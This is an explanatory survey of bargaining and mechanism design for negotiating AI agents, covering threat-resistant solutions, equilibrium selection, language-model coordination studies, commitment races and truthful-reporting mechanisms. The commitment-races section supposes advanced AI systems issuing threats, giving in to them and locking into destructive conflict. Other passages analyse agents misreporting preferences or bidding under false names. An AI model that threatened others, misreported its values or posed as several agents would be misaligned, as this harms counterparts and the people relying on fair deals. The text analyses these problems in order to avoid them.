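The ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value is an attempt at a rule that does not reward destruction. It also starts from transferable payoffs. For two players, it is the average result of two imaginary negotiations, one in which A moves first and one in which B does.

The first mover commits to an action, which may be random. The second mover would then choose the reply that was best for itself, so the first mover pays it just enough to choose the reply with the highest total instead. Let S_A be the most that A can make in this way:

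S_A = the maximum, over A's actions, of (the highest total B's reply can produce − the highest payoff B can get for itself)

S_B is the same quantity with the roles reversed. The second mover can also make an offer. It promises the first mover the same amount in return for playing its part in the best joint outcome, and keeps whatever is left. If T is the highest possible total, A gets S_A when it moves first and T − S_B when it moves second, so on average it gets

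T/2 + (S_A − S_B)/2

In the attack example, T is 8. B has no choices, so S_A is the highest payoff A can get for itself, which is 4. If B moves first, it must pay A enough to match the 4 A could get on its own, so S_B is 8 − 4 = 4. The ROSE value is (4, 4), and B pays nothing. The result would be the same if the attack left B with −105.

More generally, suppose each player can destroy any amount of the other's payoff without reducing its own, whatever else the players do. This ability does not change the ROSE value. If A moves first, it collects the highest total payoff minus the most that B can get for itself. Destroying 10 of B's payoff lowers both amounts by 10, so A collects the same amount as before.

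When one player can act and the other can only pay, no other efficient rule has this resistance while also giving each player at least what it can guarantee itself, ignoring duplicate actions and never penalising the acting player for having more options. The proof starts with a game in which A can only cooperate, which gives (4, 4). A then gets buttons that destroy its own payoff or B's, which by assumption do not change the outcome. Attacking is now equivalent to cooperating and then destroying 5 of A's payoff and 9 of B's, so adding the attack as a separate action does not change the outcome. Removing the buttons gives A fewer options, so it gets at most 4, but it can guarantee 4 by cooperating. Because the rule is efficient, B gets the other 4. When both players can act, a similar proof needs axioms that are less obvious.

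The ROSE value violates the coco axiom about extra actions. With two working sprinklers, it gives the neighbours (3, 3). If B's sprinkler breaks, S_A is 1 and S_B is 5, so the result is (1, 5). B therefore gains 2 by breaking its own sprinkler, which Kalai and Kalai wanted to prevent.

With more than two players, the ROSE value averages over all the orders in which they could move. It still gives each player at least what that player could guarantee itself. A simpler extension, which applies the Shapley value to contests between groups, lacks this property. In one example, a bomb is a player that gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't. The simpler extension gives the bomb a value close to −1, so it does better by exploding.

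When agents cannot pay each other, the ROSE method takes a proposed deal, converts the agents' payoffs at the exchange rate available there, and checks whether it selects the same deal. In the machine example, two units of A's payoff trade for one of B's, and the result is (6, 2), halfway between A's best deal, (10, 0), and B's best deal, (2, 4). A's threat to reduce B's payoff by 1 has no effect. The disagreement point matters only because it limits what each side can demand. If A could get 3 elsewhere, B's best deal would be (3, 3.5), and the result would be (6.5, 1.75).

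When several deals pass this test, the agents must choose among them. One suggestion is to bargain again over that choice, with each round guaranteeing the agents more than the last. Nobody has proved that this works in general, and an obstinate agent could still risk everything over the small amount left in dispute.

### Bread and conditional threats

The ROSE value has odd consequences for ordinary trade. Suppose a baker has already baked a loaf that a buyer values at $5, and can either hand it over or throw it away. Neither choice costs the baker anything, so under the ROSE value the buyer needs to pay only a cent. Under the coco value, the buyer would pay $2.50.

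The baker does better by agreeing on a price before baking. If the ingredients cost $1 and the buyer will certainly want the loaf, the price is $1.01. A buyer who will want it only half the time could pay $1.01 in every case, or $2.02 only when it wants the loaf. Either way, the baker makes an average profit of one cent.

Any rule that ignores constants added to payoffs, and gives an attacker nothing for holding back when it could attack without loss to itself, must also give the baker nothing for the loaf. The baker's two choices give payoffs of (0, 5) and (0, 0). Subtracting 5 from the buyer's payoffs turns these into (0, 0) and (0, −5), which are the payoffs when an attacker leaves the buyer alone and when it attacks. To tell the baker from the attacker, the rule would need information about what each side was entitled to, which the payoffs do not contain.

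The ROSE value also fails to stop conditional threats, which hurt B only if B refuses to do what A wants. Suppose B can either keep 6 for itself, giving (0, 6), or hand 5 of it to A, giving (5, 1), and A has no choice to make. The coco and ROSE values are both (0, 6). Now suppose A can set a trap in advance that destroys the 6 if B tries to keep it, but does nothing if B hands over the 5. With the trap set, B's best reply is to hand over the 5, so S_A rises from 0 to 5 and the ROSE value becomes (2.5, 3.5).

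The coco value with the trap is (3, 3). If the trap would also do another 100 damage to B, the coco value becomes (5, 1), while the ROSE value stays at (2.5, 3.5). Under the ROSE value, a player gains from a conditional threat according to what the threat could extract, and extra damage adds nothing.

Ignoring conditional threats completely may be a mistake. Suppose the 6 were A's gold and B were a burglar. The trap would then be a lock on A's safe, and a rule that ignored it would let B take everything. Conditional threats are also hard to distinguish from conditional rewards, such as a bonus that B pays only if A chooses certain actions.

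### Whether threats should count

Some defenders of the coco approach reply that threats belong in any correct account of bargaining, even if they look ugly. They attribute the ugliness partly to empathy, which the payoffs should already include. If attacking B distressed A by 4 or more, the coco value in the attack example would be (4, 4) and B would pay nothing. They attribute the rest to morality, which they see as the result of bargains people have already made. Imagining every possible threat means imagining all those bargains dissolved. People have good reason not to want that, but their reluctance doesn't show the theory is wrong.

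Kalai and Kalai point out that both sides can make commitments. When only A's sprinkler works, B could refuse to talk and expect 5, because A will want to water anyway. But A could leave first, after irrevocably instructing its gardener to water only if B pays 4. A would then expect 5 and B only 1. The coco value of 3 each is a compromise between these incompatible commitments.

These arguments are stronger for predicting what agents with equal powers of commitment will agree on than for choosing a rule to adopt in advance, because an adopted rule affects what agents prepare for. Under the coco value, A would pay up to 50 for a weapon it never meant to use, and B would have a reason to spend money on defences. The ROSE value removes the reward for weapons that simply destroy, but only if B will refuse to pay. If A expects B to give in, threatening B is still profitable, whatever rule they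 have agreed on.

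## Choosing among several acceptable outcomes

Even without threats, two agents can fail to reach a deal when several deals would benefit both. Suppose that in the machine example, A's designer has built it to insist on its Kalai-Smorodinsky payoff of 5.56, while B's designer has built it to insist on its egalitarian payoff of 3.33. A's demand takes 5.56 hours of machine time and B's takes 6.67. Together they need about 12.2 hours, but the machine has only ten available, so if neither gives way, both get 0. Either agent would have done better by accepting the other's demand, which would have left 3.33 for A or 2.22 for B.

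### Nash's demand game

This is the demand game, the demand stage of Nash's 1953 model of threats with the disagreement point fixed at (0, 0). Each agent names a payoff without seeing the other's demand. Every efficient deal that benefits both agents is a Nash equilibrium. If B demands 2.22, A's best reply is 5.56, because a smaller demand wastes hours and a larger one leaves A with nothing. If B demands 3.33, A's best reply is 3.33. A therefore needs to know which equilibrium B has in mind, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't determine that.

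Nash selected one equilibrium by assuming that the agents are slightly unsure which demands are feasible. Let p be the probability that there are enough hours for both demands, and r the amount p falls for each extra hour demanded. A chooses x to maximise xp, and stops raising its demand when p = xr. B chooses y to maximise yp, and since each unit of its payoff takes two hours, it stops when p = 2yr. So x = 2y, and they demand equal hours. As the uncertainty shrinks, the demands approach (5, 2.5), which is the Nash solution. But this only works if both agents adjust their demands to the risk of failure, which an agent built to insist on 5.56 doesn't do.

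An agent may refuse 2.22 even when the alternative is nothing. According to Torges, it may be committed to rejecting offers it considers unfair, because others will exploit an agent that accepts anything. A designer could build in this commitment, or the agent could acquire it during training or by imitating people.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In 1988, Harsanyi and Selten proposed two general criteria for choosing among equilibria. They are easiest to see in the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which tests language models on the game, sets the payoffs at 4 each if both hunt the stag and 2 each if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter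 gets 3. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares.

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it is at least as good for every player as any other equilibrium, and better for at least one. Here that is the equilibrium in which both hunt the stag. Risk dominance depends on what each player would lose by departing from an equilibrium alone. In a game with two players and two actions each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of the two players' losses is larger. A hunter who abandons the stag loses 4 − 3 = 1, so the product is 1 × 1 = 1. A hunter who abandons the hares loses 2 − 0 = 2, so the product is 2 × 2 = 4, and hunting hares is risk-dominant. To prefer the stag, a hunter must think the other is more than two-thirds likely to hunt it too.

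Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, but in 1995 Harsanyi changed his mind and favoured risk dominance. The difference matters for agents that do not trust each other. In a stag hunt, an agent with serious doubts about its partner will hunt hare, even though both would do better hunting stag.

Neither criterion helps when the agents prefer different equilibria. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, describe two principals who must each choose a communication format for their negotiating agents. A's principal has a powerful language model and prefers ordinary language. B's principal has a weaker model, pays more to process language, and prefers structured messages. If the formats differ, the agents misunderstand each other and both sides lose 2:

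| | B chooses language | B chooses structured |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses language** | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| **A chooses structured** | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

Matching on either format is an efficient equilibrium. Neither equilibrium is payoff-dominant, because A does better with language and B does better with structured messages. If both choose language, A would lose 7 by switching alone and B would lose 5. If both choose structured messages, A would lose 5 and B would lose 7. The product of the losses is 35 in both cases, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant.

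In another equilibrium, both choose at random, with A picking language with probability 7/12 and B with probability 5/12. This treats them equally, but they choose different formats slightly more than half the time. Each expects only 11/12, much less than the 3 it would get if both used the format it likes less. If they instead chose the format by a coin toss that both can see, each would get 4 on average.

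A small change in the payoffs would break the tie. If language were worth 6 to A, the products would be 40 and 35, and language would be risk-dominant. If the agents had agreed to choose the risk-dominant outcome, A would have a reason to exaggerate how much it likes language.

### Focal points and conventions

People often coordinate by using information that the payoffs leave out. Schelling used the term "focal point" for an outcome that stands out because of such information. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who win a prize if they independently choose the same number from 1 to 100. If they chose at random, they would match one time in a hundred, but many people choose 1, 50 or 100, so they match far more often.

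Once a group has settled on an equilibrium, it can become a convention, like driving on one side of the road. A convention needs no enforcement, because anyone who departs from it alone does worse. If most agents already negotiated in structured messages, A would use them too, even though it would prefer that everyone used natural language.

A focal point only helps if the same thing stands out to both agents. Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 language models sets of questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and measured how often two answers matched. When told simply to pick an answer, the models gave matching answers more often than people did. When told to coordinate, they did as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where people relied more on cultural associations. When asked for the most culturally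 relevant option, they did at least as well as people on both sets.

Longer reasoning did not help the models coordinate. One OpenAI model often wrote an elaborate rationale and then chose the first option on the list, but the first option can't serve as a focal point when each agent sees the list in a different order. Models from the same family made matching choices more often than models from different families, so agents may find it harder to coordinate when their firms buy models from different developers.

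Conflicting interests make it harder still, because each agent has a reason to notice whatever favours it. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) had two simulated players with the same decision rule play a single round of a game of the same type as the format choice. Each chose its own favourite and got nothing. Talking may not fix this. When GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played such a game repeatedly in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), it coordinated less well with messages than without them, though the study used fewer runs for this game.

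A bargaining solution could itself be a focal point. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) concludes that the Nash solution may be a good focal point. That is plausible for agents whose designers know the same literature, but that literature also contains the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions, which some agents might choose instead.

### Agents trained on different norms

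In 2021, Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when separately trained agents follow different norms. They trained the agents by trial and error on four repeated games. Two of the games, including the prisoner's dilemma, have one obvious way to cooperate, while the other two have several.

The simpler of these is a repeated game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which both agents get 0 in any round where they choose different concerts. If both choose Bach, they get (4, 1), and if both choose Stravinsky, they get (2, 2). The utilitarian rule selects Bach, which has the larger total, and the egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky, which is more equal. The Nash rule selects a coin toss between the two, which gives (3, 1.5) on average and has the highest product of payoffs. Risk dominance ties again, since the payoffs multiply to 4 for both Bach and Stravinsky.

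In the more complex game, two agents move around a grid collecting coins. They can take a "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one of them more than the other. Each round also has a "disagreement coin" that only one of them can take. Their combined reward is highest if they always take the cooperation coin, but a norm that penalises inequality lets the disadvantaged agent take some disagreement coins.

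Stastny and colleagues used two learning algorithms. With LOLA, each agent accounts for how its behaviour will change what the other agent learns. The second algorithm, a form of tit-for-tat, starts with a stated norm, such as maximising the agents' total payoff. It learns one policy for cooperating under that norm and another for punishing, and switches to punishment when the other agent appears to defect.

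In the two games with one obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate training runs usually cooperated. In the other two, performance fell slightly when separately trained agents shared a norm and sharply when they did not. LOLA has no stated norm, but in Bach or Stravinsky different training runs settled on different efficient outcomes, so agents from different runs often failed to coordinate. Tit-for-tat agents in that game did not treat a different norm as defection, so they kept choosing different concerts. In the coin game, however, they treated some of the other agent's moves as defection and punished an agent that was trying to be fair.

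The proposed remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Each agent has a list of acceptable norms and starts with one of them. If the other agent seems to be following a different norm on the list, it picks again at random from the list. It punishes only behaviour that no listed norm explains. The table gives scores for the coin game, where 0 is a complete breakdown and 1 is the best possible result under one of the norms:

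| First agent's norms | Second agent: largest total | Second agent: less inequality | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Largest total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The worst pairing scored 0.12. Making the second agent adaptive raised this to 0.69, and making the first agent adaptive raised it to 0.91. The reverse pairing scored 0.92 with fixed norms, so a difference in norms is not always harmful. The two pairings probably scored differently because the agents' positions differ. If the disadvantaged agent wants less inequality, it takes extra coins and the other agent punishes it. If the advantaged agent is the one who wants less inequality, it is willing to let the other take extra coins, but the other never does.

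These results come from favourable conditions. The agents knew each other's rewards exactly, and Stastny and colleagues wrote the lists themselves, with only two norms to choose from. In Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the agents' lists had no norm in common. Independent developers could easily produce lists with no overlap.

### The cost of being flexible

An adaptive agent invites exploitation. If it will accept either norm and the other agent will accept only one, they end up with the other agent's norm. In Bach or Stravinsky, call the agent that prefers Bach A and the other B, and suppose that two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either concert. If we ignore the rounds they lose while settling, their designers face this choice:

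| | B is flexible | B insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **A is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **A insists on Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each designer wants its agent to insist if the other agent is flexible and to be flexible if the other agent insists. So there are again two efficient equilibria, and the designers prefer different ones. The original dispute recurs one level up, as it does with the choice of a bargaining solution. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down".

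Stastny and colleagues derive a limit on how well an agent can do without being exploitable. Suppose each agent follows the norm it prefers, and the agents' policies under each norm form an equilibrium. Then neither agent can get more than it would if both followed its opponent's norm. If it could, it would gain by insisting on its own norm while its opponent followed the opponent's norm, so the policies under the opponent's norm would not be an equilibrium. In the format game, neither agent can get more than 3 when both insist on their preferred formats, although alternating between formats would give each an average of 4.

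Within that limit, agents can still do better than a complete breakdown. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends that agents with different ideas of fairness settle for partial cooperation, using graded incentives instead of a "grim trigger" that ends cooperation for good. In the machine example, suppose B considers 3.33 each fair, but A demands 5.56. B could accept A's demand with probability 0.59 and otherwise refuse. A then gets 3.28 on average, slightly less than the 3.33 it would have got by accepting B's norm, so it gains nothing by demanding more. B gets 1.31 on average. Both get less than they would from an agreement, but much more than 0. For this to work, A must know B's policy before making its demand, and B must actually refuse when the random draw comes out that way.

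Later evidence suggests that different kinds of agents make this trade-off differently. In the bargaining game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), agents that used Bayesian statistics to calculate their best offers pushed hard for gains and often rejected offers, while language models accepted most offers. People made concessions to be fair. Groups that behaved very differently could achieve similar total gains, so a good total does not show that an agent is hard to exploit.

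### The race to commit

In the format game, A can do better than bargaining if it can irreversibly choose language and prove this to B. B then gets 3 by choosing language and −2 by refusing, so B chooses language and A gets 5. A player's Stackelberg payoff is what it can secure by committing first. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022) notes that a leader who can commit to any action can guarantee herself this payoff. B has the same opportunity, so each has a reason to commit first. If each commits to its preferred option before learning what the other has done, both get −2.

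Suppose each can commit now or wait, and if both wait, they settle the matter by a fair coin toss worth 4 to each. Let q be the probability that B commits now. A expects 5(1 − q) − 2q from committing and 4(1 − q) + 3q from waiting, so committing is better whenever q is below 1/6. In the equilibrium that treats both alike, each commits with probability 1/6, and they collide in one game in 36 on average. If both waiting leads instead to the random choices worth 11/12 to each, the threshold rises to about 0.45 and they collide in about one game in five. A fair procedure for settling disputes therefore makes collisions much rarer, but it does not remove the incentive to commit early.

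Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that such races could be disastrous for advanced AI systems. His argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who might give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat unless its reputation is at stake. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the other does. The order depends on which agent learns of the other's commitment before making its own, not on which commits earlier in time.

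The race also gives each agent a reason to commit sooner, when it knows less, even though both would benefit from learning more about each other first. *The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of two AI systems that each decide to punish bullies. One considers any demand above the Nash solution to be bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. Years later they meet and become locked in a war. In the machine example, these two solutions differ by only 0.56 hours, so the disagreement that starts the war could be tiny compared with the damage the war does.

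One objection is that intelligent agents would see this coming and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that agents face pressure to commit before they have had time to work out which commitments are wise. He also thinks AI systems may be more prone to the problem than people, because they can bind themselves more easily. He presents the argument tentatively and is not certain the problem is a big one.

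Adding a third agent further complicates the order of commitments. In an example from *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023), one agent threatens to make a harmful move unless a second commits to doing what the first wants, which leaves both the second and a third worse off. If the third agent can commit before the others, it can cancel the threat.

No solution is generally accepted. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an agent avoid simulating its rival before making its own commitment, so that the rival cannot influence it. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might keep a small overlap between demands from becoming a disaster, which is also the aim of graded refusal. A safe Pareto improvement has a similar purpose. It changes how the agents bargain so that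 neither ends up worse off, however the original bargaining would have gone.

The agents, or their developers, can also commit together instead of separately. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (2020) models populations in which players can agree on an outcome before playing, and finds that this improves coordination if arranging the agreement doesn't reduce their payoffs too much. Torges thinks developers may find such agreements easier to reach than their systems would, because developers know less about which arrangement will favour them and so have less reason to disagree.

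Another option is a conditional commitment, such as "I will use structured messages if you commit to using language next time." This avoids a collision because neither agent commits unconditionally. But *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their commitment strategies or source code, which may be impractical.

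## Getting agents to report truthfully

Under the equal-gains rule, B could profit by lying about how much it valued an hour. An agent can also profit under the Nash solution by lying about its attitude to risk. Suppose A and B use the Nash solution to divide one unit of money, and both get nothing if they disagree. B's payoff is the amount it receives. A's payoff is the square root of the amount it receives, so A dislikes risk. If A reports its payoff truthfully, the Nash solution chooses A's share x to maximise √x · (1 − x), and A gets 1/3. If A claims that its payoff is also the amount it receives, the solution maximises x(1 − x), and A gets 1/2.

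Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, analysed how two agents dividing money under the Nash bargaining rule would lie about their attitudes to risk. If agents can claim to be risk-averse or risk-neutral, but not risk-seeking, each does best to claim risk neutrality, whatever the other claims. Both then report the same preferences, so the rule splits the money equally.

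No money is wasted in that case, and lying need not be wasteful when there are several goods either. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) studies a class of rules that includes the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. If two agents both misreport under such a rule, they can still reach roughly the division that a competitive market would produce if they had equal incomes.

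Lies do more harm when they can prevent a deal. Suppose A has reserved an hour on a machine and B wants to buy that hour. It is worth s dollars to A and b dollars to B, so they should trade whenever b is larger than s. Each knows only its own value and thinks the other's is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A has a reason to overstate its value and B to understate its own. If both do so, A may keep the hour even though B values it more.

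### The revelation principle

The agents could settle on a price in many ways, such as alternating offers, sealed bids or a long conversation. The revelation principle makes it unnecessary to examine each one, because an incentive-compatible mechanism can reproduce the results of any equilibrium of any such game. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, explain how to build this mechanism. It asks each agent for its value in confidence, works out what an agent with that value would have done in the original equilibrium, and carries out the result. If an agent could gain by lying to the mechanism, it could also have gained in the original game by acting as if it had a different value, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

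The revelation principle implies that if no mechanism in which honest reporting is an equilibrium can achieve a goal, no bargaining game can achieve it in equilibrium either. The principle is limited as a guide to design because the honest equilibrium may not be the only one, and the agents must trust whoever runs the mechanism with their confidential reports.

A mechanism is incentive compatible in the strictest sense if honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for each agent whatever the others report. The weaker Bayesian version requires only that honesty is best on average when the others are honest. Agents that doubt one another have good reason to prefer the strict version, because under it they don't need to guess how the others will behave.

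### Voting without payments

It is hard to make honesty a dominant strategy when agents cannot pay one another. Gibbard in 1973 and Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved this for voting rules, which choose one option based on the agents' rankings. If at least three options can win, agents may rank the options in any order, and the rule does not use chance, then honesty is a dominant strategy only if the rule is a dictatorship, where the same agent's favourite always wins.

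Suppose five agents vote on data formats X, Y and Z, and ties go to the earlier letter. Two agents prefer X, two prefer Y, and the fifth prefers Z, then Y, then X. If everyone votes honestly, X and Y tie and X wins. The fifth agent can get Y instead by voting for it.

The theorem does not apply if there are only two options, since majority voting then makes honesty a dominant strategy, or if the designer can rule out some preferences in advance. In the earlier example of two agents choosing a point on a line, an agent could gain by misstating its favourite because the process settled midway between the two stated favourites. Suppose instead that the rule picks the lower one, and that each agent likes a point less the further it is from its favourite in either direction. The agent with the lower favourite already has what it wants, and the other can only move the result lower, further from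 its own favourite. Neither has a reason to lie, although the rule favours agents that want low numbers. With three agents, picking the middle favourite also gives them no reason to lie, and it treats them alike.

Payments offer another way around the theorem, because the designer knows that every agent prefers more money to less.

### Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after work that the three economists published between 1961 and 1973, picks the outcome with the highest total reported value. It then charges each agent for whatever its participation costs the others. An agent whose participation benefits the others receives money instead. In the case of the machine hour, this works as follows:

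1. A reports s and B reports b.
2. If b is larger than s, B gets the hour. Otherwise A keeps it and nobody pays.
3. Without B, A would have kept an hour worth s, so B pays s.
4. Without A, B would have had nothing, and now it has an hour worth b, so A receives b.

If the hour is worth s = 0.3 to A and b = 0.8 to B, and both report truthfully, B pays 0.3 and A receives 0.8. B cannot lower its price by changing its report, because the price is A's report. Any report above 0.3 gets B the hour at the same price, while a report below 0.3 means B loses the hour and forgoes a gain of 0.5. If A's value were 0.9, B could get the hour only by claiming more than 0.9, and would then pay 0.9 for something worth 0.8 to it. The same reasoning applies to A. Reporting truthfully is therefore a dominant strategy for both, and the hour always goes to the agent that values it more.

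The operator, however, collects 0.3 and pays out 0.8. Each agent gains the full benefit of the trade, b − s, so the operator has to fund that benefit a second time. With these values, the operator loses 1/6 on average, counting cases without a trade as zero. The mechanism therefore lacks budget balance, which requires a mechanism to collect at least as much as it pays out.

An entry fee of 1/12 from each agent would cover the average loss if everyone took part. But A knows its value s when it decides whether to join, and it expects to gain (1 − s)²/2. If s is above about 0.59, that gain is less than the fee, so A stays out. Likewise, B stays out if its value is below about 0.41. The fee therefore violates individual rationality, the requirement that no agent expects to lose by taking part.

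Agents that signed up before learning their values would not have this problem. Each would expect to gain 1/6 from the VCG mechanism, so it would be willing to pay 1/12. Myerson and Satterthwaite credit d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet with a mechanism that is efficient and never needs outside money, but an agent that already knows its value may expect to lose from it. Two firms whose agents will trade many times could adopt such a mechanism in advance. They would then need a way to stop an agent from dropping out whenever it learned that its value was unfavorable.

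### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no cleverer set of payments can solve the problem. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- One seller and one buyer are bargaining over a single item that they cannot divide.
- Each agent knows its own value, the two values are independent, and neither agent can check the other's.
- Each value can fall anywhere within some interval, with positive probability density throughout, and the two intervals overlap.
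- Both agents are indifferent to risk, and a unit of money is worth the same to an agent whether or not it has the item.

Under these conditions, no mechanism can be incentive compatible, individually rational, budget balanced and perfectly efficient, even if incentive compatibility is required only in the weaker, Bayesian sense. By the revelation principle, the same limit applies to every bargaining game that the agents are free to leave.

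Suppose B values the hour at 0.8 but reports 0.7. It would get the hour as often as a buyer whose value really was 0.7, and on the same terms, but would gain 0.1 more each time. To keep B honest, the mechanism must let it gain at least that much more than the lower-value buyer when it reports truthfully.

These differences add up. If trade is perfectly efficient, a buyer with value t gets the hour with probability t, because that is the chance that A's value is lower. A buyer with value b must therefore expect to gain at least

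∫₀ᵇ t dt = b²/2

By the same argument, a seller with value s must expect at least (1 − s)²/2. Each of these amounts averages 1/6, so the two agents together need 1/3 on average, but trading creates only 1/6. An outsider would have to supply the missing 1/6, the same amount the VCG operator loses.

The third assumption matters more than it may seem. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is 1 or 4, the buyer's is 0 or 3, and each possibility has probability ½. If the agents agree to trade at a price of 2 whenever both are willing, they will make every worthwhile trade. Perfect efficiency becomes impossible if other values across the two intervals can occur, even with a tiny probability. The fixed price would still come very close, since it would fail only in those rare cases.

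In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) show that when agents would pay more for an item if they were richer, efficient trade is possible as long as their payoff functions do not respond too strongly to their private information. The paper also cites results showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. A market with many agents making interchangeable offers should therefore lose less efficiency to private information than two agents that can deal only with each other.

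### How much a double auction loses

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed a simple procedure for two traders, now known as a double auction. Each trader submits a sealed price. If B's offer is at least as high as A's asking price, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. Otherwise, A keeps the hour.

Neither agent is honest in this game. In one equilibrium, A asks for ⅔s + ¼ and B offers ⅔b + 1/12. If s = 0.3 and b = 0.8, A asks for 0.45, B offers about 0.62, and they trade at about 0.53. If b is only 0.5, B offers about 0.42 and they do not trade, although both could have gained from a trade.

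With these strategies, the agents trade only if b exceeds s by at least ¼. This happens 28% of the time, although they could both gain from trading 50% of the time. But the trades they miss are the least valuable, so the average gain is 9/64, or about 84% of the available 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that for these values, no game that respects individual rationality and needs no subsidy has an equilibrium with a higher average gain.

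| Procedure | The agents trade if | Average gain from trade | Share of available gain | Operator's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | b > s | 1/6 | 100% | loses 1/6 |
| Double auction | b ≥ s + ¼ | 9/64 | 84% | 0 |
| Fixed price of ½ | s < ½ < b | 1/8 | 75% | 0 |
| Broker seeking profit | b ≥ s + ½ | 1/12 | 50% | earns 1/24 |

The revelation principle turns the double auction into a mechanism in which agents report their values truthfully. The operator arranges a trade if the buyer's report b exceeds the seller's report s by at least ¼, and sets the price at (s + b + ½)/3. The agents no longer need to shade their reports, because the formula already includes the shading. But the operator must refuse to arrange a trade when the seller reports 0.3 and the buyer reports 0.5, even though everyone can work out that a trade would help both sides. If the agents expected to reopen talks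 after a refusal, they would have a reason to misreport.

The fixed price loses more of the gains from trade than the double auction, but it is much simpler for the agents. Each says whether it will trade at ½, and answering honestly is its best strategy whatever the other does. In the double auction, each agent's best price depends on what it believes about the other, and bad equilibria exist. If A always asks for 1 and B always offers 0, neither can gain by changing its own strategy, and they never trade. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that a fixed price can secure at least half of the possible gains whenever the seller's median value is below the buyer's. This guarantee is modest, but an agent that distrusts everything it has heard about the other side may still prefer the fixed price.

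The last row of the table describes an operator that follows its announced rules but sets them for its own benefit. Myerson and Satterthwaite consider a broker through whom all trade must pass. To maximize profit, the broker offers to pay A b − ½ and charge B s + ½, and the trade happens only if both accept. These prices halve the gains from trade. A company that owns the only channel between two agents could therefore profit from blocking deals that both of them want.

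### One bidder under several names

The VCG mechanism also depends on knowing who is taking part. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) pointed out in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* that a bidder on the internet can pose as several bidders by using several email addresses. Agents that can be copied with little effort make this even easier.

Suppose a seller sells two goods through the VCG mechanism. X values the pair at 10 and Y values it at 8, and neither has any use for one good alone. If both bid honestly, X wins the pair and pays 8, the value Y loses because X takes part.

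Y can do better by entering under two names, each bidding 10 for a different good. These bids total 20, so they beat X's bid of 10. To set the first name's charge, the operator works out the most the other bidders could get without it. That is 10, either from giving the pair to X or from giving one good to Y's second name. With the first name present, the second name gets a good for which it bid 10, so the others appear to have lost nothing and the first name pays 0. The second name pays 0 for the same reason. Y gets the pair for free, X gets nothing, and the seller's revenue falls from 8 to 0.

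Y takes a risk by bidding 20 for goods worth 8 to it. If another bidder had offered 9 for the first good, Y would have had to pay 9 under its first name and would have lost 1. But a bidder can also gain from false names without exaggerating its values. In an example from Yokoo and colleagues, one bidder values each of two goods at 7 and a rival values the pair at 12. Under one name, the first bidder wins both goods and pays 12. If it splits its bid between two names, it pays 5 under each, or 10 in total.

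A false-name-proof mechanism is one in which each participant does best by telling the truth under a single name, whatever the others do. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no such mechanism is always efficient when bidders can bid on combinations of goods.

1. Two separate bidders each want one of the goods and value it at 10. Together they beat the rival, so they should win. Neither can have to pay more than about 4, because a bidder with a value just above 4 should also win, and a bidder with a value of 10 could copy its report.
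2. Replace these two bidders with one that values each good at 10. It could enter under two names and pay about 8 in total, so the mechanism must not charge it more than that under one name.
3. Now suppose that this bidder values each good at only 6. It should lose, since the pair is worth 12 to it and 14 to the rival. But by claiming to value each good at 10, it can win the pair for about 8, so it has a reason to lie.

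The VCG mechanism is safe from false names if a new bidder never adds more to the total value of the best allocation when joining a group of bidders than when joining only some of them. This condition holds, for instance, if the goods are identical and each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. It can fail when goods are worth more together than apart, as they are to X. The operator must also reject any bid that violates the condition, because a false report can violate it even when everyone's true values satisfy it.

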